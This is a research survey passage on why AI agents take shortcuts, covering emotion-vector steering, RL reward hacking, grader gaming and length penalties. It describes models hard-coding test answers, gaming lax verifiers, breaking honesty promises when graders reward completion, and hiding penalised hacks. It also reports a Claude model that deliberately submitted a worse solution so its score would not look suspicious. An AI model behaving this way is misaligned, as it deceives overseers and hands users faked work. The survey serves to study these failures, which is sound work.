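In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that "functional emotions" is too strong a name for what Anthropic found. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term for behaviour that resembles that of a person in an emotional state and that is partly driven by the model's internal representation of the emotion. Goldenberg and Gross reply that human emotions involve both interpreting a situation and reorganising how the person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They see partial evidence that Claude interprets situations in this way, but they find no reorganisation, because each pass through the network has the same fixed structure and an emotion vector shifts the output just as any other feature of the context would.

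This objection matters for the comparison with operators because people who are short of time look at less information, as the students choosing gambles did. However, an agent makes thousands of passes through the network during a task, so it could open fewer files or run fewer tests even though every pass has the same structure. Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure whether steering has this effect, so the objection remains open.

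In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) asks whether such states work like pleasant or unpleasant feelings, or are something else, such as a belief about how a character feels or a judgement about how well things are going. A cool-headed chess player, for example, can see that their position is getting worse without much displeasure. Williams also notes that a person's own pain differs from the thought of someone else's, whereas Claude's vectors do not distinguish between the assistant and other characters in this way.

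People try to escape unpleasant feelings, for example by taking a painkiller, but Williams found no test of whether a model acts to change its own internal state. The closest is an experiment in which Ren and colleagues gave models a command for ending a conversation. Models used it more in the kinds of conversations they reported as making them less happy, which looks a little like stopping early to escape discomfort. But the link was much stronger in some models than in others, and models may simply have learned that certain topics are inappropriate.

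These points count against saying that Claude has unpleasant feelings in any full sense, but they matter less to the question of what causes shortcuts. If a belief that "this character is desperate" made cheating more likely, it would have part of the effect that pressure has. Calling this role-play would not change that, because an agent does its work by playing the part of an assistant, and the code it writes in that role is real.

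A bigger problem is that steering is artificial. A vector may affect a model much less in normal use than when researchers push it up or down. Williams describes a study by Gilg and colleagues of a vector that tracks which tasks a model prefers. Steering with it changed the choices of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, but removing it left the model's natural choices almost unchanged. In Claude, suppressing the "desperate" vector reduced cheating on the summation task below the unsteered rate, which suggests that the vector has some influence in normal use. But subtracting a vector can also push the model towards an opposite state, so the reduction may not come only from removing the natural one.

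### Evidence from other models

Two replications tested whether emotion vectors exist outside Claude. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied Anthropic's method to Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pretrained. In Claude, the main dimension along which the vectors vary correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The match with ratings of emotional intensity was less reliable in both replications.

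These results show that models other than Claude also have emotion vectors. Neither replication involved steering, so they don't show whether the vectors affect behaviour. Much of the pattern may simply reflect how people use emotion words. In Gemma 2, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness in the stored representations of individual tokens, before any layer had processed them.

Hollowell also found that most of the passages in which Gemma's "desperate" vector was most active had no relevant emotional content, and that the peaks often fell on words such as "don't" and "couldn't". Across all 171 emotions, 53% of the highest peaks fell on numbers, punctuation, spaces or function words. The figure for random directions in the activations was 66%, so the emotion vectors did better than chance, and they usually picked out emotional passages as a whole. A steady rise in a vector's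 activity over many failed attempts is therefore better evidence than a spike on a single phrase, such as the remark about 501k tokens.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that does not depend on steering. When the researchers repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, several indicators of frustration rose and the model broke rules more often. On one measure, it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often than it did without the rejections.

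A simpler explanation is that rejection also gives the model information. Even a system without frustration might try something else if its honest answers kept failing. Jhaveri and colleagues addressed this by training a version of the model on its own narrated solutions. Given the same history of rejection, this version showed less frustration and broke fewer rules. Both versions had the same information, so the difference must have come from how they responded to it. However, the training may have changed more than frustration, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

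They take a sympathetic view of such states, but agree that the states are weaker when they arise naturally than when they are produced by steering. They cite a study by Tagliabue and colleagues in which steering with a "pain" vector made models choose harmful options in 25–75% of trials. Without steering, situations that activated the same vector never led to a harmful choice. They also report that a small amount of extra training stopped Gemma from showing frustration when rejected. That would make an agent's reaction to failure much easier to change than a person's.

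In at least some models, repeated failure activates a state that can make cheating more likely, so something in these agents probably does play the role of felt pressure. But this state may explain only a small share of the shortcuts that agents take in ordinary work. We do not know whether it makes them skip checks or stop early, since the experiments on Claude measured cheating and blackmail.

### Do agents experience anything?

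None of these experiments can show whether an agent feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply subjective experience, and Anthropic does not treat the vectors as evidence for or against it.

Asking a model whether it feels pressure or fatigue does not help much. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude Mythos Preview, the model expressed great uncertainty about its own moral status in every interview, and in 83% of them it also raised the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable. When Anthropic traced such hedging to the training data, it often found material about uncertainty over consciousness. An agent that denies feeling stressed may likewise be repeating what it learned to say.

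Philosophers also disagree about what would count as such a feeling. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the answer for language agents depends on what pleasure and pain are. If pleasure is a distinctive quality of experience, these agents probably lack it. But most philosophers of wellbeing prefer theories on which a sensation is pleasant because of the subject's attitude towards it, such as wanting it to continue. These theories make it more plausible that a machine could feel pleasure.

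## Does rewarding finished tasks teach agents to take shortcuts?

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to take a shortcut if the grader scores the shortcut as finished work, whether or not the agent feels anything. Experiments so far suggest that the main problem is graders that accept faked or unfinished work, rather than the reward for finishing itself. But rewarding only success also gives an agent no reason to admit failure.

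### How a score changes the model

Several of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, for example eight. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
2. A grader scores each attempt, for example 1 if the code passes all its tests and 0 if it does not.
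3. The training software calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give the usual formula for the third step:

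advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight attempts fail, and the eighth passes only because the model wrote the expected test answers into its code. The mean score is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The shortcut therefore gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failed attempt gets about −0.38.

An honest solution would also have scored 1 and received the same +2.65, because the formula does not depend on how an attempt passed. After the update, the model is more likely to write test answers into its code on this task. It may also do so on other tasks, since it uses the same weights for all tasks.

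The size of the boost depends on how many attempts in the group pass:

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Training reinforces a shortcut most strongly when it is the only attempt that passes, which is most likely on tasks the model can rarely solve honestly. On easier tasks, honest solutions also pass, so training reinforces them too.

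An agent that stops and explains why it cannot finish scores 0, the same as one that submits broken code. In the example, its advantage would be −0.38, so training would make the agent slightly less likely to admit that it cannot finish, even if the user would much prefer that to a faked solution.

Training can also teach an agent to be careful through the same arithmetic. Suppose four of the eight attempts include a test run before finishing, and three of these pass, compared with one of the other four. Each pass then has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the attempts with a test run average +0.5 and the others −0.5. Training will make test runs more common. If both groups pass equally often, both averages are zero and training favours neither. A check that catches an error only once in 200 attempts, like the one in the earlier human example, will hardly affect the average.

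Habits can also spread without helping an agent earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple artificial system in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and not on an added trait. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good actions and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to reproductive success, predicted these changes closely. Confident final reports could spread among agents the same way, because successful attempts often end with one. The model might then write the same kind of report after a failure.

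### A strict checker and a lax one

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used logic puzzles to test whether a model's use of shortcuts depends on the grader. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name, which gives the right labels without finding a rule that explains them.

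A lax checker accepts any answer that labels the given trains correctly, including a list of trains by name. The researchers also built a strict checker, which renames all the trains and cars before testing the answer. A real rule still works because the colours and other properties stay the same, but a list fails because it uses the old names.

They then trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker that set the reward. They scored both copies with both checkers throughout training, on a scale with a maximum of 10. The copy trained with the lax checker improved about equally on both scores until around step 250, when its strict score levelled off while its lax score kept rising. By the end, the gap between the two scores was about 3.5 points. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

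This is good evidence that a faulty grader can cause shortcuts, because the two runs differed only in their grader. But it is only one pair of runs, with a small model on one kind of puzzle.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to models that were already in use. The models took about 40 shortcuts on the easier half and about 460 on the harder half. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model of its generation, accounted for almost three quarters of the total, while the full GPT-5 took four. The increase on harder puzzles therefore depends heavily on one weak model, although GPT-5 mini showed it too.

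GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer. It took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, where it used about eleven times as many tokens as at low. The shortcuts therefore do not look like a way to save effort. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, the model also found a real rule more often, 44% of the time at high compared with 8% at low. Longer reasoning probably gives a model more time to find any answer that might pass. Helff and colleagues interpret the shortcuts as a fallback for when the search for a rule becomes too hard.

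In some answers, the list looked like a rule. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, and then named each car. The researchers suspect that training encouraged the model to hide its shortcut. The instruction to write a rule could also explain the wording.

The comparison between models is less convincing than the training experiment. None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as lacking this kind of RL took the shortcut, but the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Two versions of Olmo 3 also took no shortcuts, even though they were trained with RL in which a program checks the answers. Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained this way for longer, took 13. So RL with an automatic checker does not always produce this shortcut, but more of it may make the shortcut more likely.

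### Does ordinary coding practice have the same effect?

Most developers do not set out to reward cheating, so it matters what happens when an agent trains on coding tasks with reasonably sound tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) included a comparison that addresses this. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. One version, the assigned-rules model, learned that it should follow the rules because the constitution says so. Another, the value-grounded model, learned that the rules serve American interests.

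Some copies then practised on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. In some of these tasks, the model could see and even edit the test cases that decided its score. Other copies practised fixing bugs in ordinary software, and the researchers restored the original tests before grading, so editing the tests gained nothing. Both kinds of training lasted 50 steps.

Afterwards, the researchers measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No correct solution can pass, and the prompt tells the model to stop and point out the contradiction. On the part that uses short programming problems, the results were:

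| | After ordinary coding RL | After RL on hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned-rules model | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded model | 6.4% | 13% |

The assigned-rules model had also cheated 0.5% of the time before ordinary coding RL. The value-grounded model's rate rose to 6.4% after this training. On the other part of ImpossibleBench, which uses larger software projects, ordinary coding RL made both models cheat less.

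Ordinary coding RL raised just one of these four rates, and only modestly. This suggests that rewarding finished tasks is not enough to teach cheating, and that whether cheating earns the reward matters most. The comparison is less clean than the one with the trains, because the two kinds of training used different tasks as well as different graders, and the researchers ran ordinary coding RL only once per model.

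Some measures also worsened after ordinary training. On written tasks that state an easily gamed scoring rule, the assigned-rules model's rate of gaming rose from 23% to 30%. On a test of lying, its rate of lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2%, and the value-grounded model's rose from 18.2% to 22.7%. One possible reason is that the tests used in training grade the code and not what the agent says about it, so even a perfect test would not discourage an agent from claiming to have run a check it skipped. However, there was only one run per model, so the increases may have other causes.

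Both models had learned not to game evaluations, but this did little to stop them from learning to cheat on the hackable tasks. Khursheed and colleagues also added conversations, including some about gaming a metric, in which a second model rewarded answers that followed the constitution. These conversations made up about a quarter of the text that the model generated in training, but they did not reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench. The model could answer questions about gaming correctly in conversation and still cheat in code.

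### When does a shortcut take over?

Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has tried it. If a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including it, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Larger groups make it easier to find correct solutions to hard problems, but also to find loopholes.

Deng and colleagues studied this in 325 training runs, in which two small Qwen3 models made more than 19 million attempts at programming problems. They left one of two loopholes open. In the first, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the code but did not show the function, and the model could get full reward by writing its own version. In the second, the model could see some example tests and write their answers into its program. One program for a grid-colouring problem contained answers for three grid sizes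 and returned 0 for all others.

The researchers count hacking as dominant once at least half of the attempts in a training step use the loophole. Hacking became dominant sooner when models made more attempts per problem, as one would expect. But how often a model hacked before training did not reliably predict how soon this happened, and some models that started with more hacking took longer to reach that threshold. The learning rate and the order of the problems also mattered, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results.

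Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the shortcut. That would fit how group scoring works, since an attempt gets the largest boost when it is the only one in its group to pass.

The researchers built a simulator called SimHack to predict when hacking would take over. Using data from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted when hacking would typically start in the larger one with an error of about 11%. The researchers also used it to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real training, hacking took over 97% later on average with these than with four more conventional orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. So developers can affect how soon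 a model learns to use a loophole, even when the loophole stays open. But these were small models with planted loopholes, and a developer may not know which loopholes to look for.

Hacking on one problem could also make hacking more likely on others. In the runs with visible tests, programs that passed the examples but were simply wrong were fairly common at first, while programs that clearly had the answers written into them were much rarer. Yet writing in the answers came to dominate, presumably because it reliably passes the visible tests on almost any problem.

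A model also has to try a good habit before it can be rewarded for it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the models' earlier training text showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, RL taught them the switch in nine of ten runs with small groups. When the switch was much rarer in that text, RL strengthened the old habit and left the models worse than before. Similarly, an agent that almost never says a task is impossible may not learn to say so, even if the grader would reward it.

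### Learning what the grader wants

A model might learn a separate trick for each test, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The second is more worrying because the model could then find shortcuts in situations that never came up in training. It is also hard to detect, since the model will behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that aimed only to improve its abilities, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true. If a model ignores graders, which documents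 it was trained on should make little difference to its behaviour, or should move it towards what the leadership wants.

Both copies then did a coding task in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. With an early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty did so 24% of the time. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewards.

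The late version of o3 broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents taught it to do so. Learning that the grader values honesty brought the rate down. This suggests that the model would keep its promises if it expected a reward for doing so, which is partly encouraging, but it also means that its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader.

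The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, so later versions probably weren't just more responsive to all the documents.

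Some models write about graders without being prompted. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the fake video that Codex made of a software bug, this took more work than an honest attempt to look finished. Reward can explain such behaviour more easily than a wish to save effort can, because training reinforces whatever scores well, however laborious.

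The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo were trained differently, and the variety of their training may be one of the differences that matter. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes a model more likely to learn to seek reward in general, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

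Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. If researchers can measure these pressures during real training, they may be able to tell whether a model is picking up a shortcut because the shortcut itself earns reward or because it happens to accompany something that does.

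### Guessing when honest work fails

The incentive not to admit failure should be strongest on problems that a model cannot solve properly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They counted it as a shortcut if a model guessed an answer, or searched for one by trial and error, when the problem called for a derivation. The shortcut rate was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test.

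A panel of AI judges made these classifications. Checked against human experts on 300 solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions, so the exact rates are uncertain. One model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The standard prompt contained no time limit, but when the model got stuck, it wrote "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact" and gave the correct shape from memory.

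Ren and colleagues conjecture that RL explains this behaviour, but they did not test the idea with a training experiment. If the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing is a better policy than giving up, because a guess has some chance, however small, of scoring 1, while giving up always scores 0.

Some of their results fit this idea. The shortcut rate was 16% on a difficult physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. A formula is harder to guess and check than a whole number, so guessing should earn less reward on the physics benchmark. But the researchers caution that this pattern does not establish a cause.

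Other results suggest that RL on final answers may not be the main cause. If it were, one might expect the models with the most reasoning training to guess the most. But GPT-4.1, an older model without an extended reasoning stage, had the highest rate, at 60%. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones, as did Claude Opus until version 4.8, which took more than 4.7. Weaker models may simply get stuck more often, and any model trained to give answers may tend to guess when it is stuck.

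Developers could give some credit for reporting failure. Suppose success earns 1 and an honest report of failure earns 0.2 instead of 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so the model would do better to report that it is stuck. But a genuine attempt with a 10% chance of success also earns 0.1 on average, so the model might give up on hard problems it could occasionally solve.

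Instructions against shortcuts can similarly reduce correct solutions, although the experiment that showed this involved no training. Ren and colleagues told three models not to guess and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share they solved correctly without a shortcut also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3% overall and from 26.7% to 20.9% in physics.

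### How similar is this to human learning?

In Zohar and Erev's account of routine safety, uneventful experience strengthens a worker's habit of taking shortcuts. RL strengthens an agent's shortcuts in much the same way. In both cases, the habit grows because the feedback is good. The risk of a rare accident does little to discourage a worker who has never had one, and an error that the grader never detects does not discourage an agent at all.

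The closest human parallel is the surgical checklist. A nurse could get into trouble for leaving a box blank, but nobody noticed a false tick. A blank box is like an agent's admission that it did not finish, and a false tick is like an answer that fools the grader. In the hospital, as in the train puzzles with the lax checker, it was easier to satisfy the check than to do the work. Penalties can make the problem worse if they apply only to the shortcuts that someone detects. Deng and colleagues note that when developers penalise the hacks that a monitor catches, the model may learn to hide them.

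The saw operator's case is less similar, because his saw could injure him even if his supervisor never looked. During RL, an agent often works in a copy of a software project, where broken code harms nobody. The agent gets no signal that anything went wrong unless the grader tests for the damage.

The two kinds of learning also differ in scale. The saw operator's habit developed over about 1,500 cuts, while the average training run in Deng and colleagues' study contained about 59,000 attempts, and the model learned from many of them at once. Every copy of the model then has what it learned, whereas a nurse's habit spreads only if colleagues pick it up.

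People also keep learning on the job. A nurse who hears that a skipped check harmed a patient may change her habits the same day. A user who discovers an agent's false report can correct the agent in that session, but the model will be just as likely to write another in later sessions unless its developers add a warning to its instructions or train it again. An agent's habits are therefore slower to correct from experience, but one successful correction can reach every copy.

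Perhaps the most important difference is in what workers and agents gain by saving effort. A worker who skips a one-minute check gains a minute straight away and may feel relieved. Under a simple pass-or-fail reward, an agent gains nothing by finishing early, because a pass scores 1 whether it took ten steps or a thousand. The agent learns a shortcut because the shortcut passes more often than its honest attempts do. Saving steps is an advantage in itself only if extra steps reduce its expected reward, for instance because it may run out of them or because the developers have added a length penalty.

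## What do token and cost limits do?

Token limits can give an agent a reason to finish early, which a simple pass-or-fail reward does not. Developers have good reasons to set these limits. As Avilla points out in *Budgets* (2026), an unattended agent may spend all night retrying an unreliable test, and its owner may find out only when the bill arrives. But people use "budget" for several different limits, and a model can detect only some of them.

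### Three kinds of limit

A length penalty deducts a little from the reward for every token the model generates during training. The usual penalty never appears in the text, so the model cannot detect it during or after training.

A hard cap stops the work. In Anthropic's programming interface, the max_tokens setting cuts off a response at a set length. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap in dollars. When a session reaches the cap, the platform lets the current request finish, then pauses the session and resumes it if the user raises the cap. The model cannot detect a hard cap unless the harness reports it. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation of a small open-source tool for running agents, gives this as the reason for showing agents how much of their budget is left. Without a countdown, the agent starts on another file and the software shuts it down.

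Users choose an effort or budget setting when they give the agent a task. Whether the model can detect the setting depends on the product. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's gpt-oss receives the effort level as a keyword in its instructions, while software enforces Qwen3's thinking budget by interrupting its reasoning. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a more visible budget, shown as a running countdown of the tokens left for the whole job. This budget is advisory, and the model sometimes exceeds it.

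Models only loosely follow requests to use a set number of thinking tokens. In a test from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on average when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024.

### The price of a token

A common length penalty gives a correct answer of L tokens a reward of

1 − γL,

and a wrong answer 0, where γ is the price per token. Suppose careful work is right 90% of the time and takes 4,000 tokens, while quick work is right 80% of the time and takes 1,000. The average reward is the chance of being right multiplied by 1 − γL:

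| Price per token (γ) | Careful work | Quick work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.828 | 0.784 |
| 0.00005 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Training favours careful work at the lower token penalty and quick work at the higher one. The two earn equal reward when 0.9(1 − 4,000γ) = 0.8(1 − 1,000γ), which gives γ ≈ 0.000036. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) mentions the risk that, if the penalty is too high, long answers earn no reward even when they are right. At γ = 0.00005, this happens at 20,000 tokens.

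A token penalty especially discourages checks that rarely find anything. Suppose the careful worker could add a 200-token check that fixes one attempt in 200, raising its success rate from 90% to 90.5%. At γ = 0.00002, the check raises the reward from 0.828 to 0.829, but at γ = 0.00003 it lowers the reward from 0.792 to 0.791. If the grader cannot detect the error that the check would catch, the check lowers the reward at any positive γ, so training teaches the model to leave it out.

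Hollnagel wrote that a machine can trade efficiency against thoroughness only if it is designed to. A length penalty builds in this trade-off, and γ sets how much weight efficiency gets relative to thoroughness. The developer chooses only γ, while training determines which steps the model drops.

### What length penalties do to accuracy

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trained two small reasoning models on 2,470 competition mathematics questions, with and without a penalty of this kind. They then tested the models on four sets of problems, from school-level word problems (GSM8K) to a hard competition (AIME25). The results show accuracy, with average tokens per answer in brackets:

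| Test | R1-Distill, no penalty | R1-Distill, penalty | DeepScaleR, no penalty | DeepScaleR, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1% (1,921) | 76.1% (421) | 87.2% (1,424) | 77.2% (224) |
| MATH500 | 86.1% (4,166) | 84.3% (3,069) | 89.5% (2,843) | 89.1% (2,036) |
| AMC23 | 76.1% (6,953) | 74.5% (5,336) | 82.3% (4,468) | 79.4% (3,226) |
| AIME25 | 25.0% (11,202) | 23.3% (10,160) | 30.8% (7,994) | 27.5% (6,437) |

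The penalised models were less accurate on every test. The runs also used slightly different versions of RL, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap. But on GSM8K the penalised models also did worse than they had before this training, when they scored 81.2% and 86.9%.

These results also show that the habit persists when tokens are no longer scarce. The tests put no penalty on tokens and allowed up to 16,384 per answer, but DeepScaleR used 224 on the school problems and got more of them wrong. The students in Payne's gambling experiment, by contrast, looked at less information only in the choices that had a time limit. A model whose weights have changed keeps the habit after the limit is lifted, unless its developers trained it to adjust or someone finds an instruction that makes it work more carefully.

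Peng and colleagues identify two faults in the usual penalty. The first is that wrong answers distort the comparison of lengths, because they score 0 however long they are and so lower the group average. Suppose two of eight answers are right and each has 4,000 tokens. The formula compares each with 2/8 × 4,000 = 1,000 tokens, so both count as 3,000 tokens too long even though they are the same length. At γ = 0.00005, this lowers the advantage of each from 0.75 to 0.60. However, GRPO then divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which in this example gives +1.73, the same as without a penalty. This fault may therefore matter less than it seems from the formula.

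The second fault is that a fixed per-token penalty does not adjust for difficulty. Hard problems need long answers, so the total penalty is largest where reasoning is most needed. On easy problems, it may be too small to remove repetition.

Peng and colleagues' remedy compares lengths only among correct answers and reduces the length penalty when few attempts succeed. With it, R1-Distill scored 26.5% on AIME25 using 9,616 tokens, a higher score with fewer tokens than without a penalty. Leaving out the adjustment for difficulty lowered the score to 21.9%, while leaving out the separate comparison of correct answers lowered it only to 25.4%. Failing to adjust for difficulty therefore seems to be the more serious fault on hard problems. But it doesn't explain why the penalised models lost most on the easiest test. They were trained only on competition questions, and may have continued to give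 short answers on other kinds of problems, for which nobody had tuned the penalty.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that penalizing every reasoning step equally badly reduced accuracy on AIME problems, while a more selective penalty shortened reasoning without this loss. Models can reason more briefly without becoming much less accurate, but crude penalties often reduce their accuracy substantially.

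### Does a penalty remove checks?

None of these experiments measured how often the model checked its work. Peng and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty could still make a model skip necessary verification on very hard problems, but they did not test this.

Some common measures of efficiency treat checking as waste. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, describe one called outcome efficiency, the share of its total tokens that a model has used when it first reaches the correct answer. A model that finds the answer after 600 tokens and uses 400 more to confirm it scores 60%, and would score 100% if it skipped the confirmation. But at token 600 the model has no confirmation that its answer is right. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) similarly has a category for reasoning that continues after the last edit and a fully successful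 test. In one example, an agent that had been told to be certain went back to check requirements the tests might not cover, as a careful programmer would.

However, agents also write a lot that serves no purpose. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a model mark text that repeated known information, fetched the same unchanged data again or was padding. They treated unnecessary exploration separately, because it may have been reasonable at the time. When they removed 41–46% of an agent's reasoning as it worked, its performance largely held up. But on one set of short tasks, deleting the marked text from the first turn reduced the share solved from 75.3% to 65.6%. A penalty aimed only at padding might be nearly harmless, but a price per token applies to useful checks as well.

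### Shorter reasoning without a penalty

Reasoning can also shrink without a penalty for length. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts and accounts broke the company's policies. The prompt told the model to go through the policies step by step, and the reward depended on whether the model's final label was correct. During training, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and ended as little more than "true" or "false".

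Liu and colleagues describe no length penalty for this run, so such a penalty probably didn't cause the change, which they call reward hacking. Perhaps the written reasoning did little to help the model choose the right label, so the reward didn't reinforce writing it. We also cannot tell how much checking disappeared, since a model can do some comparisons in its activations without writing them down.

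The model's measured rate of factual errors fell when its explanations were shorter, largely because it made fewer statements that could be wrong. Anyone who judges agents by errors in their reports could likewise mistake shorter reports for more accurate ones.

As a remedy, the researchers later rewarded reasoning of a target length. This raised the F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, from 0.47 to 0.54 in one model but left it at 0.49 in another. When a separate model also graded the reasoning against a list of criteria, the scores rose to 0.60 and 0.61. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but these results suggest that grading the quality of the reasoning helps more than rewarding its length.

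### When the budget runs out

A hard token cap does the most damage to a method that produces its answer only at the end. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that, at half the full token budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 17% of questions correctly when the cap cut off its reasoning and 53% when it answered without written reasoning. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under caps from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that those with more concise reasoning tended to lose less accuracy. Payne's simulation showed the same pattern, with crude decision rules losing less accuracy than thorough ones.

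The effect of a token cap also depends on how it is applied. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), software stopped the reasoning at a chosen point and left tokens for the answer. Many models did better this way than when they reasoned freely, because long reasoning could use up the tokens needed for the answer.

Agents may also lose the chance to test their work. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that check other agents' work. Exploring the task and testing the program drew on the same budget, and most of the high-effort runs on two kinds of task used it up. In one banking example, the agent could not complete its test because it had run out of budget. Its program was one of eight that had never fully passed a test on a correct solution. The agent's final response admitted this in all eight cases, so none of them was a shortcut.

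An agent may also stop long before it reaches the cap. In *SeVerus* (2026), two agents, Sol and Luna, had $5 per attempt to fill in missing parts of proofs that programs work correctly. Sol mostly ran out of money. Luna's tokens cost about 18 times less, but it often stopped with money left, for reasons that had no basis in the task. Both agents also filled gaps with placeholders that made the proof checker accept a step without proof. When the software flagged these, the agents usually went back to work, and 67 of Sol's 72 flagged attempts and 101 of Luna's 138 ended in a real solution. The agents could often do the work they had skipped, so detecting a shortcut may help more than raising the cap.

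### Turning effort up and down

An effort setting often relies on a length penalty that the developer applied during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate versions of the model with different length penalties and context windows to produce three modes. The highest mode also adds an instruction that begins by asking for maximum effort with "no shortcuts permitted". Sun and colleagues report that another model, Inkling, was trained with a numerical effort value and a cost per token. When a user chooses low effort in such models, it brings out habits the model learned when using more tokens was penalized.

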